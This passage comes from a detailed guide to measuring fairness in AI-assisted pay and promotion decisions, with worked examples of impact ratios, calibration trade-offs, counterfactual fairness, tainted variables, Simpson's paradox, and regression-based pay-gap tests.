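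The ratio also depends on how common the outcome is. Promotion rates of 10% and 7% give a ratio of 0.7, which fails, although the groups are only three percentage points apart. Rates of 60% and 50% are ten points apart but give a ratio of 0.83, which passes. If the tester mistakenly compared the shares who were *not* promoted in the first case, 90% and 93%, the ratio would be 0.97 and would pass. The tester should always compare the rates at which people receive the benefit, and should report the difference in percentage points beside the ratio.

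For software that produces a score instead of a decision, the New York rules use a scoring rate, the share of a group that scores above the median of everyone assessed. In the city's second example, 54.3% of men and 44.7% of women have a "culture fit" score above the median. The ratio is 0.82, which passes the four-fifths rule. But only 25% of Asian women score above the median, compared with 75% in the highest-scoring groups, a ratio of 0.33. The scoring rate is also a weak guide to promotion, because it ignores how far above the median people score. Two groups could have the same scoring rate even if all the top scorers came from one of them.

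### Counting only the people who are ready

Equal selection rates are a suitable measure if the standard of fairness gives every eligible employee the same claim to promotion. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) raises two objections to this measure. First, an employer could equalize the rates by promoting well-qualified people from one group and unqualified people from the other. Second, if a larger share of one group is qualified, even a perfect prediction of who is qualified would produce unequal rates.

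Their alternative, which they call equal opportunity, compares true positive rates:

true positive rate = people who are ready and selected ÷ people who are ready.

Equal opportunity requires equal true positive rates, so that people who are ready for promotion have the same chance of selection in both groups. A stricter version, equalized odds, also requires equal false positive rates, so that people who are not ready have the same chance of selection in both groups. A perfect prediction passes both tests. Hardt and colleagues argue that this creates the right incentive, because an employer that judges one group badly has to collect better information about it.

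The measure fits a standard of desert in which people earn promotion by being ready for it. Its weakness is that it ignores what led some people to become ready and others not. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) warns that equalized odds may do nothing to close the gap between groups. *On Formalizing Fairness in Prediction with Machine Learning* (2017) cites the philosopher Richard Arneson's objection that equality of opportunity cannot cope with "stunted ambition". If a company never encouraged women to apply for management training, the women who would have done well in it are not among the ready, so the true positive rate does not count them.

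An employer can see how the people it promoted performed, but not how the others would have performed. In practice, "ready" therefore usually means that a person had a good enough rating from a manager or score on a test before the decision.

A score is calibrated within groups if it means the same thing in every group. Among people to whom the software gives a 60% chance of being ready, about 60% should be ready, whichever group they belong to. If 60% meant one thing for men and another for women, managers would have a reason to treat a man and a woman with the same score differently. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) make this argument in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. But calibration is a standard of accuracy and does not settle how the employer should share out promotions.

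### Why the measures conflict

Suppose groups A and B have 100 people each. The company's ratings show that 40 people in A and 20 in B are ready for promotion, and there are 30 places. In each of the following plans, the company promotes only people who are ready.

| Places for A and B | Selection rates | Impact ratio | Share of the ready promoted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 and 10 | 20% and 10% | 0.5 | 50% and 50% |
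| 16 and 14 | 16% and 14% | 0.875 | 40% and 70% |
| 15 and 15 | 15% and 15% | 1.0 | 37.5% and 75% |

The first plan gives ready people in both groups the same chance of promotion and fails the four-fifths rule badly. The last plan promotes both groups at the same rate, but a ready person in B is twice as likely to be promoted as one in A. The middle plan changes the first just enough to pass the rule, but a ready person still has a 40% chance of promotion in A and a 70% chance in B.

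Even if the company had 60 places and promoted everyone who is ready, the impact ratio would still be 0.5. As long as the company promotes only ready people and gives them equal chances, the impact ratio equals the share of B who are ready divided by the share of A who are ready, here 20 ÷ 40. The company could raise the ratio by promoting people from B who are not ready, but this would break equalized odds unless it promoted unready people from A at the same rate.

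Calibration adds a second conflict. Suppose the company's software cannot identify exactly which 60 people are ready and gives each person a score of either 60% or 10%.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People scoring 60% (of whom ready) | 60 (36) | 20 (12) |
| People scoring 10% (of whom ready) | 40 (4) | 80 (8) |
| Average score of ready people | 55% | 40% |
| Average score of people not ready | 30% | 15% |

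The scores are perfectly calibrated. Among people who score 60%, 36 of 60 in A and 12 of 20 in B are ready, which is 60% in each group, and the lower scores also match the share of people who are ready. Yet a ready person in B scores 15 points lower on average than a ready person in A. If the company shortlists everyone who scores 60%, it will include 90% of the ready people in A and 60% of those in B.

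A better-designed score could narrow this difference but not remove it. Kleinberg and colleagues considered three conditions: calibration within groups, equal average scores for the people who are ready, and equal average scores for the people who are not. They proved that all three can hold only if prediction is perfect or the groups have the same proportion of ready people. The example shows why. Calibration means that the scores in each group must add up to the number of ready people in it. If *y* is the average score of ready people and *x* that of everyone else, and both are the same in A and B, then

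40*y* + 60*x* = 40 and 20*y* + 80*x* = 20.

The first equation gives *y* = 1 − 1.5*x* and the second gives *y* = 1 − 4*x*. Both hold only when *x* is 0 and *y* is 1, so the software would have to give every ready person 100% and everyone else 0%. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version, in which all three conditions can nearly hold only if one of the two exceptions nearly holds. The result also applies to scores that managers assign by hand.

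The theorem came out of a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Its critics showed that its error rates differed between Black and white defendants, and its defenders correctly replied that its scores were calibrated. Employers can expect the same argument over promotion software.

### The reply that the measured difference is wrong

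All of this assumed that the ratings were accurate. Someone in group B might object that B has as many ready people as A, but the ratings failed to identify half of them.

If that is true and each group has 40 people who are truly ready, promoting 20 people from A and 10 from B gives a ready person a 50% chance in A but only 25% in B. Promoting 15 from each group gives a ready person a 37.5% chance in both. The second plan, which looked biased against A, therefore satisfies both equal opportunity and equal selection rates. It still doesn't help the 20 ready people in B whom the ratings overlooked, because all 15 promotions in B go to people with good ratings.

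In *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (2016), Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian formalized this disagreement by separating the quality an employer cares about, such as knowledge of the job, from what the employer can observe, such as years of experience. One view, "what you see is what you get", is that the observation closely matches the real quality. The other, "we're all equal", is that groups do not differ in the real quality, so any difference in their records reflects how the employer measured that quality or how people came to have those records. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) writes the first view as Y′ = Y, where Y′ is true readiness and Y is recorded readiness, and the second as Y′ being independent of group. It adds that Y′ is typically impossible to measure, so the tester has to make an assumption about it.

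The tester cannot get around this by calculating more fairness measures from the same table. Hardt and colleagues showed that measures based only on the group, the recorded outcome and the prediction can be the same in situations that call for different judgments about fairness. Evidence from outside the ratings helps, such as a work sample that assessors mark without knowing who did it. The truth may also lie between the two views. If the ratings missed ten ready people in B instead of twenty, equal chances for everyone who is ready would mean about 17 places for A and 13 for B.

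### Counterfactual fairness

Counterfactual fairness tackles the problem of biased records directly, by making the tester spell out where the bias entered. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call a prediction fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group. Formally,

P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a).

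Here Ŷ is the recommendation, A is the protected attribute, such as sex, and X is everything else the employer knows about the person. U stands for unobserved background factors, such as skill. A←a′ means that the tester sets the attribute to a different value, a′, in a causal model.

Suppose managers rate men half a point higher than equally skilled women, and software recommends a raise of 1% for each rating point. A woman who earns $60,000 has a rating of 3.5. The tester first infers her skill from her rating, allowing for the lower ratings women get. The tester then changes her sex in the model, keeping her skill the same, and recalculates her rating and raise. As a man, she would have a rating of 4.0 and get a raise of 4% instead of 3.5%. The recommendation fails the test because her raise is $300 less than it would be if she were a man.

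Removing sex from the data would not have helped, because the rating already contains the half point. Kusner and colleagues proved that a recommendation passes if it depends only on factors that the protected attribute does not influence. Here the company could subtract half a point from men's ratings before calculating raises.

A tester can turn the definition into a score for the whole workforce. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) describes one such score, the fraction of people whose predicted result would change if their demographic information were different and all other factors stayed the same. Because all other factors stay the same, a tester who changes the woman's sex leaves her rating at 3.5, so her raise doesn't change and the software passes. The test can detect software that uses sex directly, but not software that repeats the bias in a rating.

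The main objection to counterfactual fairness is that the result depends on the causal model. A tester who believed the ratings were accurate would leave out the half point and find nothing wrong. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) points out that someone first has to choose which counterfactual worlds to consider and how to judge their closeness to the real one. The size of the shortfall can depend on whether the woman, as a man, would have chosen the same degree or taken the same parental leave, and there may be no fact about what she would have done.

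*Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (2022) argues that the definition adds little to demographic parity, or equal selection rates. The two should be closely linked, because if changing people's sex never changes their chance of promotion, and men and women start with the same mix of underlying talent, both groups must have the same promotion rate. I think the causal model is still useful when a company wants to know what to repair, since an impact ratio of 0.5 does not show whether the ratings, the training or the shortlist produced it. But a company that adopts counterfactual fairness should expect the same conflict with equal true positive rates whenever its records show one group as less ready.

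### Matching the measure to the decision

| Decision | Standard | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus or raise | Equal shares | Gini or Theil index of pay |
| Bonus or raise | Equity: pay in proportion to contribution | Gini or Theil index of pay per unit contributed |
| Bonus or raise | Priority for the worst off | Lowest payment, average pay of the lowest-paid tenth, or generalized Gini function |
| Bonus or raise | Need | Share of each group that falls below the agreed minimum |
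| Salary | Equal average pay for each group | Raw pay gap |
| Salary | Equal pay for people alike in accepted factors | Adjusted pay gap |
| Promotion | Every eligible person has the same claim | Selection rates and impact ratio, with the four-fifths rule as a warning line |
| Promotion | Everyone who is ready has the same claim | True positive rates |
| Promotion score | A score means the same in every group | Calibration within groups |
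| Raise or promotion | Group membership makes no difference, directly or through other factors | Counterfactual fairness |
| Shifts and tasks | Nobody prefers another person's bundle | Envy-freeness, or envy-freeness up to one task |
| Deliveries on fixed pay | Nobody carries an avoidably heavy load | Heaviest workload compared with the minimax share |

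## Choosing whom to compare and which factors to adjust for

The same pay records can show a large gap or none, depending on whom the tester compares and which differences between them the tester adjusts for. The tester should make both choices, like the choice of standard, before anyone sees the results. Otherwise, with ten optional factors that can each be included or left out, the tester could pick from 1,024 estimates of the pay gap.

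### Two managers and one year

Robert and colleagues' fictional managers, Bob and Sue, illustrate the problem. Suppose this time that Sue sells $600,000 in six months and then takes six months of maternity leave, while Bob sells $1,000,000 in twelve months. Bob sells $400,000 more over the year, but Sue sells more per month worked, $100,000 compared with about $83,300. If software recommends a 1% raise for every $200,000 of annual sales, Bob gets 5% and Sue gets 3%. If it instead projects Sue's monthly rate over a full year, she gets 6%.

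Monthly sales seem the fairer basis for comparison if the months were equally busy. Sue may have worked the busy half of the year. If Bob sold $600,000 of his $1,000,000 in those same six months, their sales for that period were equal and neither has earned a larger raise than the other. The safest approach is therefore to compare their sales in the same months, or in the last full year both worked.

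Leave affects records other than sales. Robert and colleagues point out that Sue will have attended fewer sales meetings and finished fewer training sessions than Bob. A tester who corrects her sales for the leave but then adjusts for training brings the effect of the leave back into the comparison.

Comparing all women with all men can reveal a pattern but not what Sue should have received. A better comparison is between her and managers of either sex over the months she worked. The next step is to compare everyone who took leave with everyone who didn't, to check whether the system penalized leave itself.

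### Same job or work of equal value

The narrowest comparison is between people in the same job. It can miss unequal pay where men and women do different jobs, because a company can pay its male and female cooks identically and still underpay a department staffed mostly by women. A wider comparison is between different jobs that make comparable demands, called jobs of equal value. The company has to score its jobs to identify them.

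The European Institute for Gender Equality, an EU agency, publishes a method for comparing jobs. Under its *EU-wide guidelines on gender-neutral job evaluation and classification* (2026), a committee rates each job on 14 subfactors and converts the ratings into points, up to 1,200. Skills can earn up to 480 points, responsibility 420, effort 180 and working conditions 120. Members rate each job on their own before they meet to agree on the ratings. They rate what the job requires, not the person doing it, and they ignore what it currently pays.

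EIGE's worked example is a fictional catering company with 275 workers. Its sous chefs score 480 points, and its lead event coordinators, whose department is 75% women, score 475. The company treats the two jobs as equal in value and gives both a monthly pay range of €4,666 to €5,702. It could still pay every sous chef €5,600 and every lead coordinator €4,700, a gap of 16%, so a tester should compare what people actually earn as well as the pay ranges.

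The weights are the method's weak point. Communication skills can earn up to 96 points and physical effort up to 48. If the company swapped those weights, a job with the highest physical demands would gain 48 points and one with the highest communication demands would lose 48, although the work hadn't changed. EIGE describes its weights as illustrative and wants an objective reason for any change. The choice of subfactors can also favour one group. In another EIGE example, a logistics company gave credit for "technical innovation", which suited its mostly male IT staff, then noticed that no subfactor covered the constant rescheduling done by its mostly female coordinators.

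Cut-off points between bands cause smaller errors. EIGE's default bands are 120 points wide and one ends at 480, so one more point would have put the sous chefs in a higher band than the coordinators. Comparing jobs with similar scores avoids this.

An employer that regards market pay as fair will object that the score leaves out how scarce good chefs are. EIGE would answer that the market undervalues work done mostly by women. It blames this undervaluation for the EU's average gender pay gap of 12%, according to Agence Europe's *European Institute for Gender Equality publishes guide to fairer pay in Europe*. Scoring jobs can't resolve that disagreement, so the company has to settle it in its written standard.

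EIGE warns employers not to base new grades on existing salaries. Software that matches jobs to levels does this if it learned the levels from those salaries, so it needs a separate check for how it learned them.

### Tainted variables

After choosing whom to compare, the tester must decide which differences between them to adjust for. Suppose groups A and B perform equally well and both deserve a score of 80. An AI system scores A correctly but underrates B by 5 points, and each point adds $100 to a person's pay.

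| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| True performance | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| AI score | 80 | 75 | 5 points |
| Average bonus | $8,000 | $7,500 | $500 |
| Bonus at an AI score of 75 | $7,500 | $7,500 | $0 |

People in B lose an average of $500 each. If the tester adjusts for the score, which is a tainted variable, the gap disappears because the adjustment compares people in B with people in A who performed five points worse.

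Leaving the score out can mislead as well. Suppose B's average score is 12 points lower, with 7 points due to a real difference in performance and 5 due to bias. The raw gap is $1,200 and the gap after adjusting for the score is zero, but the unfair part is $500. Neither including nor excluding the score gives that figure, so the tester needs separate evidence of how much of the score difference is bias.

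Universities have argued for decades about whether to adjust for academic rank when comparing men's and women's pay. CAUT, Canada's association of university teachers, explains that rank is tainted if gender influences who gets promoted, and that adjusting for it can then hide part of gender's effect on pay. It also reports the opposite concern, that leaving rank out can lead analysts to attribute pay differences to the wrong cause. If men hold senior posts only because they have worked there longer, analysts who ignore rank may attribute the effect of seniority to gender.

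Some economists reject adjusted pay gaps as evidence about discrimination, because discrimination may itself affect people's education and occupation. *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) defends them as a measure of one kind of discrimination. In its model, the adjusted gap measures discrimination in setting wages, while the raw gap also includes discrimination in access to education and occupations, and any difference in the occupations people prefer. This seems the right way to read the bonus example. The adjusted gap there is zero because the formula that turns scores into dollars treats everyone alike. The unfairness is in the scoring, and can be found only by testing the scores.

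### Deciding whether a factor belongs

The National Academies' *Reference Guide on Multiple Regression*, written for US judges, quotes a 1989 ruling that a pay analysis starts by specifying every "legitimate" factor that could explain a pay difference, but the hard part is deciding which factors are legitimate.

*Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2018) uses the case of the Duke Power Company to show how adjusting for a factor that has little to do with the job can hide a disparity. In 1955 the company made a high school diploma a condition of promotion, which drastically reduced the number of eligible Black employees. The US Supreme Court found in 1971 that the diploma had little to do with doing the job well. Suppose 60 of 100 white employees and 20 of 100 Black employees had diplomas, and the company promoted 40% of those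 who did. It would promote 24 white employees and 8 Black employees. Adjusting for the diploma would remove this gap, even though the diploma rule caused it, because the promotion rate among employees with diplomas is 40% in both groups.

Jung and colleagues propose adjusting for a factor only as far as it predicts the result the decision-maker legitimately wants. The tester first uses all the available information to estimate that result for each person, then compares decisions about people with the same estimate. They tested this on 2.2 million police stops of pedestrians in New York, where the legitimate aim of a search was to find a weapon. The racial gap in searches was substantially larger when they adjusted for the estimated chance of finding a weapon than when they adjusted for every recorded factor.

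The same idea works for pay. Suppose a degree adds $10,000 to salaries but only $2,000 to the value of a person's work, and 50% of the men and 30% of the women have one. The 20-point difference in degrees accounts for $2,000 of the raw pay gap (20% of $10,000), but only $400 of that (20% of $2,000) reflects more valuable work. An ordinary adjustment would remove the whole $2,000 from the gap, while this method removes only $400 and leaves $1,600 for the employer to explain.

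A factor that is missing from the data can create a false gap. For example, more of the men than the women may be on call at night, and the payroll file may not record it. As a last step, Jung and colleagues ask how strong such a factor would have to be to explain the gap. If on-call duty pays $4,000 a year, the share of men who do it would have to be 40 percentage points higher than the share of women to explain a $1,600 gap. A manager can usually say whether that difference is plausible.

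The method needs an objective that the employer can measure without relying on a biased rating. A tester can therefore put three questions to each factor:

1. Does the company's written standard accept it as a reason for a larger share?
2. Does it predict good work, according to evidence that doesn't come from the pay or rating system under test, and by how much?
3. Could the employer, its managers or its software have influenced it unfairly?

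The tester should not adjust for a factor that fails question 1 or 2. If a factor passes both and the employer had no influence over it, the tester should adjust for it, up to the amount it predicts. If the employer had influence over it, the tester should report the gap with and without the factor, then test the factor itself as though it were pay.

| Factor | Predicts good work? | Employer's influence | Treatment |
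|---|---|---|---|
| Months worked | Yes, for annual totals | Little | Adjust |
| Sales | Yes | Some, through territories and shifts | Correct for territory and shifts, then adjust |
| Diploma the job doesn't need | No | Little | Leave out |
| Salary in a previous job | Weakly | None, but earlier employers may have been unfair | Leave out |
| AI performance score | Perhaps | Strong | Report both gaps and test the score |
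| Job grade | Usually | Strong, through promotion | Report both gaps and test promotion |

### Pooling departments

Combining departments can hide unfairness even when the tester adjusts for no factors. Suppose two departments each have 100 people from group A and 100 from group B.

| | A promoted | B promoted | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First department | 50% | 80% | 0.63, against A |
| Second department | 50% | 20% | 0.40, against B |
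| Both together | 50% | 50% | 1.00 |

Both departments fail the four-fifths rule badly, in opposite directions, and the company as a whole looks perfect.

Pooling departments can also reverse a gap that exists in each of them. Suppose sales promotes 40 of its 80 people from group A (50%) and 11 of its 20 from group B (55%). Support promotes 2 of its 20 people from A (10%) and 10 of its 80 from B (12.5%). B does better in both departments, but overall the company promotes 42% of A and 21% of B. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. It happens here because most of B works in support, which promotes only 12% of its people, compared with 51% in sales.

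Whether to rely on the departmental figures or the pooled gap depends on how people came to be in their departments, so a tester should calculate both and find that out. If people chose their departments freely, the company can reasonably cite the departmental figures. If the company's software steered people from B into support, then department is a tainted variable and the pooled gap is the better measure of what B lost.

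The best evidence that pooling hides real disparities comes from hiring, not from pay or promotion. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Stanford University, examined about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Every applicant played online games made by the vendor pymetrics. Its software compared their play with that of at least 50 current employees in the role and either recommended them or did not.

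Across all positions combined, the software recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule. The researchers then examined each position separately and counted adverse impact only where the ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant. They found adverse impact against Black applicants in 10.6% of the positions they could test and against Asian applicants in 5.3%. Those positions received 25.9% of all applications from Black applicants and 14.7% of those from Asian applicants. If the software had recommended both groups at the rate of the most favored group, about 11,500 more applications from Black applicants and 29,300 more from Asian applicants would have gone forward.

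Grouping similar jobs did not help much. The combined ratio for Black applicants to management positions was 0.87, even though 14.7% of those positions showed adverse impact.

Testing hundreds of positions produces some false alarms by chance, so the researchers applied a statistical correction. Without it, 17.6% of positions would show adverse impact against Black applicants. Shares of applications are also often confused with shares of applicants. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), the researchers' own summary, gives 26% and 15% as shares of applicants, but in the paper they are shares of applications. Among Black applicants, 30.7% applied to at least one position with adverse impact against them.

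The study covers one vendor and one kind of test, and the researchers had no measure of how good the applicants were or whom the employers finally hired. It also doesn't show why the gaps arose. Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, said in *Algorithmic Monoculture in Hiring* (Smith, 2026) that the games may pick up behavior that stands in for race, but she called this a guess. In promotion, as in hiring, pooling results across jobs can hide gaps within individual jobs. The vendor's published audits pooled results and found no problem, so an employer that buys promotion software should ask for separate results for each of its own jobs.

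### Missing data and small groups

A tester can compare groups only if the records show who belongs to them. About 60% of the applicants in the hiring study had no recorded race. Bommasani and colleagues also excluded any position where fewer than 30 applicants had reported their race, which left 772 of 1,746 positions for testing adverse impact against Black applicants. They therefore expect their results to understate the problem. The rates could also be too high or too low if people who withhold their race do better or worse than others in their group.

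Auditors who lack data on race sometimes estimate it. A common method in US lending uses a person's surname and neighborhood. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) shows that these estimates mix the groups together. Suppose group A earns $60,000 on average and group B earns $59,000. If 20% of the people labeled B really belong to A, and 10% of those labeled A really belong to B, the labeled groups average $59,200 and $59,900. The measured gap is then $700 instead of $1,000, even though most of the labels are right.

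The error can also make the gap look larger. The method is more likely to mislabel someone from A as B if they live in a mostly B neighborhood, and such neighborhoods may be poorer. If the people wrongly labeled B earn only $55,000, the average for everyone labeled B falls to $58,200 and the measured gap grows to at least $1,700. Xin and colleagues studied car insurance prices in North Carolina and concluded that using guessed race can either shrink or enlarge the measured gap. An employer will usually do better to ask staff their race, explain why it is asking, and report how many declined to answer.

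Small teams are a problem even with complete records, because a single promotion can change the result. Dropping them would leave many women out of the test, and pooling them brings back the problem with departments. Instead, the tester can calculate how many promotions women would be expected to receive in each team, then add up the differences between the actual and expected numbers. Suppose ten teams each have four women and six men and promote two people. If sex made no difference, women would receive about 0.8 promotions per team, or eight in all. If they received three, the shortfall is five, which no single team could have revealed. Teams that favor women would still cancel out teams that favor men, so the tester should also look at each team's difference.

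### People in more than one group

Testing for sex and race separately can miss bad treatment of a group defined by both. Suppose a company has 100 white men, 100 white women, 100 Black men and 100 Black women, and promotes 20% of each of the first three groups but 13% of Black women. It then promotes 16.5% of women and 20% of men, a ratio of 0.83, and the ratio of Black to white employees' promotion rates is the same. The company passes both tests, even though the ratio for Black women compared with any of the other three groups is 0.65.

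Testing every combination of demographic characteristics soon makes the groups too small. Two sexes, five racial groups and three age bands make 30 combinations, so a company with 600 employees would have 20 people in each on average. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (Tomar, 2025) left out groups with fewer than 25 people from its audit of prediction models built on US census survey data.

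Even with complete demographic data, the combination of race and sex identified as worst off changed 58.4% of the time between runs that used different random samples. A company that names its worst-off group from one year's promotions may be reporting a chance result. It should choose in advance the combinations it has reason to worry about, pool several years of data for the same jobs, and report how often the worst-off group changes when it repeats the analysis on different samples.

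## Testing whether pay is fair

Once a company has chosen its comparison groups and the factors it accepts, most of the pay test consists of compiling pay records and then running a regression. Compiling the records deserves as much care as the statistics, because a regression can't detect a gap in bonuses if the payroll file leaves bonuses out.

### The procedure

1. List every element of pay, including salary, bonuses, commission, stock, overtime and allowances. The National Partnership for Women & Families, an American advocacy group, likewise advises employers to count more than base salary. If a man and a woman both earn $80,000 and he also gets $10,000 more in stock, a test of salaries finds nothing. Test the total and then each element, since higher salaries for women could mask a bonus formula that favors men. Convert part-time pay to a full-time rate.
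2. Group comparable jobs. The California Commission on the Status of Women and Girls' *Intro Into Measuring The Pay Gap* gives a rule of thumb for when a job has enough people for its own regression: at least 30 in total and at least 5 in the smaller of the two groups. A job with 24 men and 6 women qualifies.
3. Compute the raw gaps, for the whole company and within each job group. Use medians as well as averages, because a few executives with large stock awards can move an average a long way.
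4. Regress the logarithm of pay on sex or race and the accepted factors. The logarithm makes the model work in percentages, so a $2,000 shortfall counts for more on a salary of $40,000 than on one of $200,000.
5. Examine the residuals, the differences between what individuals earn and what the model predicts for them.
6. Repeat the test after each pay round with the same factors, so that a change in the result reflects a change in pay and not in the model. It is better still to run it on the proposed amounts as well, while the company can still alter them.

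### Reading the regression

In *Closing the Gender Gap in Salary Increases*, Alfitian, Deversi and Sliwka (2023) analyzed the salaries, including target bonuses, of 8,951 employees at a large technology firm. They ran four regressions, each with more factors than the last.

| Factors adjusted for | Coefficient for women | Pay gap | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country and business unit | −0.131 | 12.3% | 10.0% to 14.4% |
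| The same, plus job family | −0.099 | 9.4% | 7.6% to 11.2% |
| The same, plus job level | −0.023 | 2.3% | 1.7% to 3.0% |
| The same, plus tenure, age and working time | −0.023 | 2.3% | 1.7% to 2.9% |

The pay gap in each row is 1 − *e*^*b*, where *b* is the coefficient. In the third row, women earned about 2.3% less than men with the same job in the same country and unit, or roughly $1,860 on a salary of $80,000. Alfitian and colleagues describe the first gap as about 13% because they quote the coefficient itself.

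The confidence interval comes from the standard error, which is 0.0034 in the third row. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives coefficients from −0.030 to −0.017, or gaps from 1.7% to 3.0%. The interval is useful even though a company's payroll is not a sample, because salaries differ for many reasons unrelated to sex, and the interval shows how far those differences could have moved the estimate. Here the whole interval is well below zero, so chance is a poor explanation for the gap.

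Job level accounts for most of the drop in the table, and it may be a tainted variable. The last two models explain 99% of the variation in log salaries, yet the gap remains. A vendor therefore can't prove that pay is fair by citing a high percentage of explained variation.

Pay can be unequal even when the confidence interval for the gap includes zero. Suppose a job has 25 men and 5 women, and salaries typically vary by 10% around what the model predicts. The standard error is then about 4.9%, so women would have to earn about 10% less for the result to be statistically significant, and the test would usually miss a true gap of 5%. If thirty such jobs each had a 5% gap, thirty separate tests might flag only a few of them. One regression covering all thirty, with a separate baseline for each job, would have a standard error of about 0.9% and detect the gap easily. But a pooled regression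 can miss gaps that favor men in some jobs and women in others, so a tester needs both the pooled regression and the separate tests.

Testing each job group separately also produces false alarms. A company that tests 52 fairly paid groups at the 95% confidence level should expect two or three statistically significant pay gaps by chance. *Basics of Regression Analysis for Pay Equity Studies*, by the consultancy Edgeworth Economics, notes that a significant gap may also reflect a factor missing from the data. Such a gap is therefore a reason to investigate by a set deadline.

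### From the average to individuals

For jobs with too few people for their own regression, the California Commission on the Status of Women and Girls' *Measuring Pay Equity* suggests fitting a model to the whole company that leaves out sex and race, using it to predict each person's pay, and expressing any shortfall in standard deviations. Suppose the model predicts $70,000 for an employee who earns $63,000. Her residual is ln(63,000 ÷ 70,000), or −0.105. If the residuals have a standard deviation of 0.05, she is 2.1 standard deviations below her predicted pay.

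In a company of 1,000 people, about 23 would fall more than two standard deviations below their predicted pay even if the residuals were random noise. The tester should therefore read the file of each person on the list before concluding that they are underpaid. Some of the low salaries will have an ordinary explanation, such as a recent transfer, and others will be due to a missed raise or a job classified at the wrong level. The tester should also check whether any group is overrepresented on the list. If women make up 30% of the staff and 60% of the list, that is worth knowing even if every case has a plausible explanation.

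Comparing a woman's pay with a prediction based on both men's and women's salaries understates a shortfall that all the women in a job share. If half the people in the job are women and they earn 6% less than the men, the prediction falls about halfway between the men's pay and the women's, so a typical woman appears only 3% underpaid. To estimate what she would earn if the company paid her like a man, the tester has to predict her pay from the men's salaries alone.

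### The Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition

A regression with one coefficient for sex assumes that a year of experience adds the same percentage to a man's pay as to a woman's. The Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition, named after two economists, drops that assumption. It uses one equation for men and another for women, then splits the raw gap into a part that differences in the accepted factors explain and a part that they do not. It works on log pay too, but dollars are easier to follow. Suppose the equations are

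men's pay = $40,000 + $2,000 × years of experience

women's pay = $39,000 + $1,800 × years of experience.

Men average 10 years of experience and women 8, so the average man earns $60,000 and the average woman $53,400, a gap of $6,600. Part of the gap comes from men's two extra years of experience, but those years are worth $4,000 at men's rates and $3,600 at women's.

| Reference | Explained by experience | Not explained |
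|---|---|---|
| Men's rates | 2 × $2,000 = $4,000 | $1,000 + 8 × $200 = $2,600 |
| Women's rates | 2 × $1,800 = $3,600 | $1,000 + 10 × $200 = $3,000 |

The unexplained amounts differ because they are based on different pay scales. The average woman has 8 years of experience and earns $53,400. A man with 8 years earns $56,000, so she would gain $2,600 if the company paid her as it pays men. The average man has 10 years of experience and earns $60,000. A woman with 10 years earns $57,000, so he would lose $3,000 if the company paid him as it pays women. The $400 difference is the average man's two extra years multiplied by the extra $200 that men earn for each year of experience. More data won't settle which amount to use, because the choice depends on what a year of experience would earn in a fair company.

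If the company thinks it pays men properly and women too little, men's rates are the natural reference. They also give the cost of correcting women's pay, which for 100 women would be $260,000 a year. Some analysts use a rate between men's and women's. At $1,900 for each year of experience, for instance, experience explains $3,800 of the gap and leaves $2,800 unexplained. Analysts should not estimate that rate by pooling men and women and leaving sex out of the equation, because experience would then absorb some of the effect of sex and the explained part would be too large.

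Before running the test, a company should say which version it will treat as the main one. It should then report both, with the two equations, the group averages and confidence intervals. In this example, it could report that 39% to 45% of the gap is unexplained. It should be more careful about splitting the unexplained part further, into $1,000 for starting pay and $1,600 for experience. That split works for years of experience, which have a real zero, but with performance ratings, renumbering the scale from 1–5 to 0–4 would change the split without changing anyone's pay.

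As with any adjusted gap, explaining a difference doesn't show that it is fair. Experience doesn't justify the $4,000 if women have less of it because the company used to hire few of them.

### How old gaps survive in new recommendations

Suppose men in a job earn $60,000, equally good women earn $57,000, and the company employs as many women as men. A model trained to predict pay makes the smallest errors when it predicts $60,000 for men and $57,000 for women. If the model has no information about sex or anything that stands in for it, its best prediction is $58,500 for everyone, and paying new hires that amount would remove the gap among them. If the model is also given each candidate's previous salary, its predictions can move back toward $60,000 and $57,000. Accuracy in predicting past pay is therefore a poor reason to choose a model, since the most accurate model in this example reproduces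 the whole gap.

In a lawsuit against Google, women accused the company of asking job candidates from 2011 to 2017 for their prior pay, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge OKs Class Action Status for Suit by Women Employees Suing Google* (2021).

For current staff, a percentage raise has a similar effect without any machine learning. If both groups in the example get 3.2% a year, the $3,000 gap grows to about $4,100 after ten years, and each woman will have earned about $34,700 less over that time. The gap is still 5% of men's pay, so a regression on log pay shows no change. A tester must also report the gap in dollars to show that it is growing. If the company instead spent the same money on equal dollar raises, the gap would stay at $3,000 and fall to about 3.7% of men's pay.

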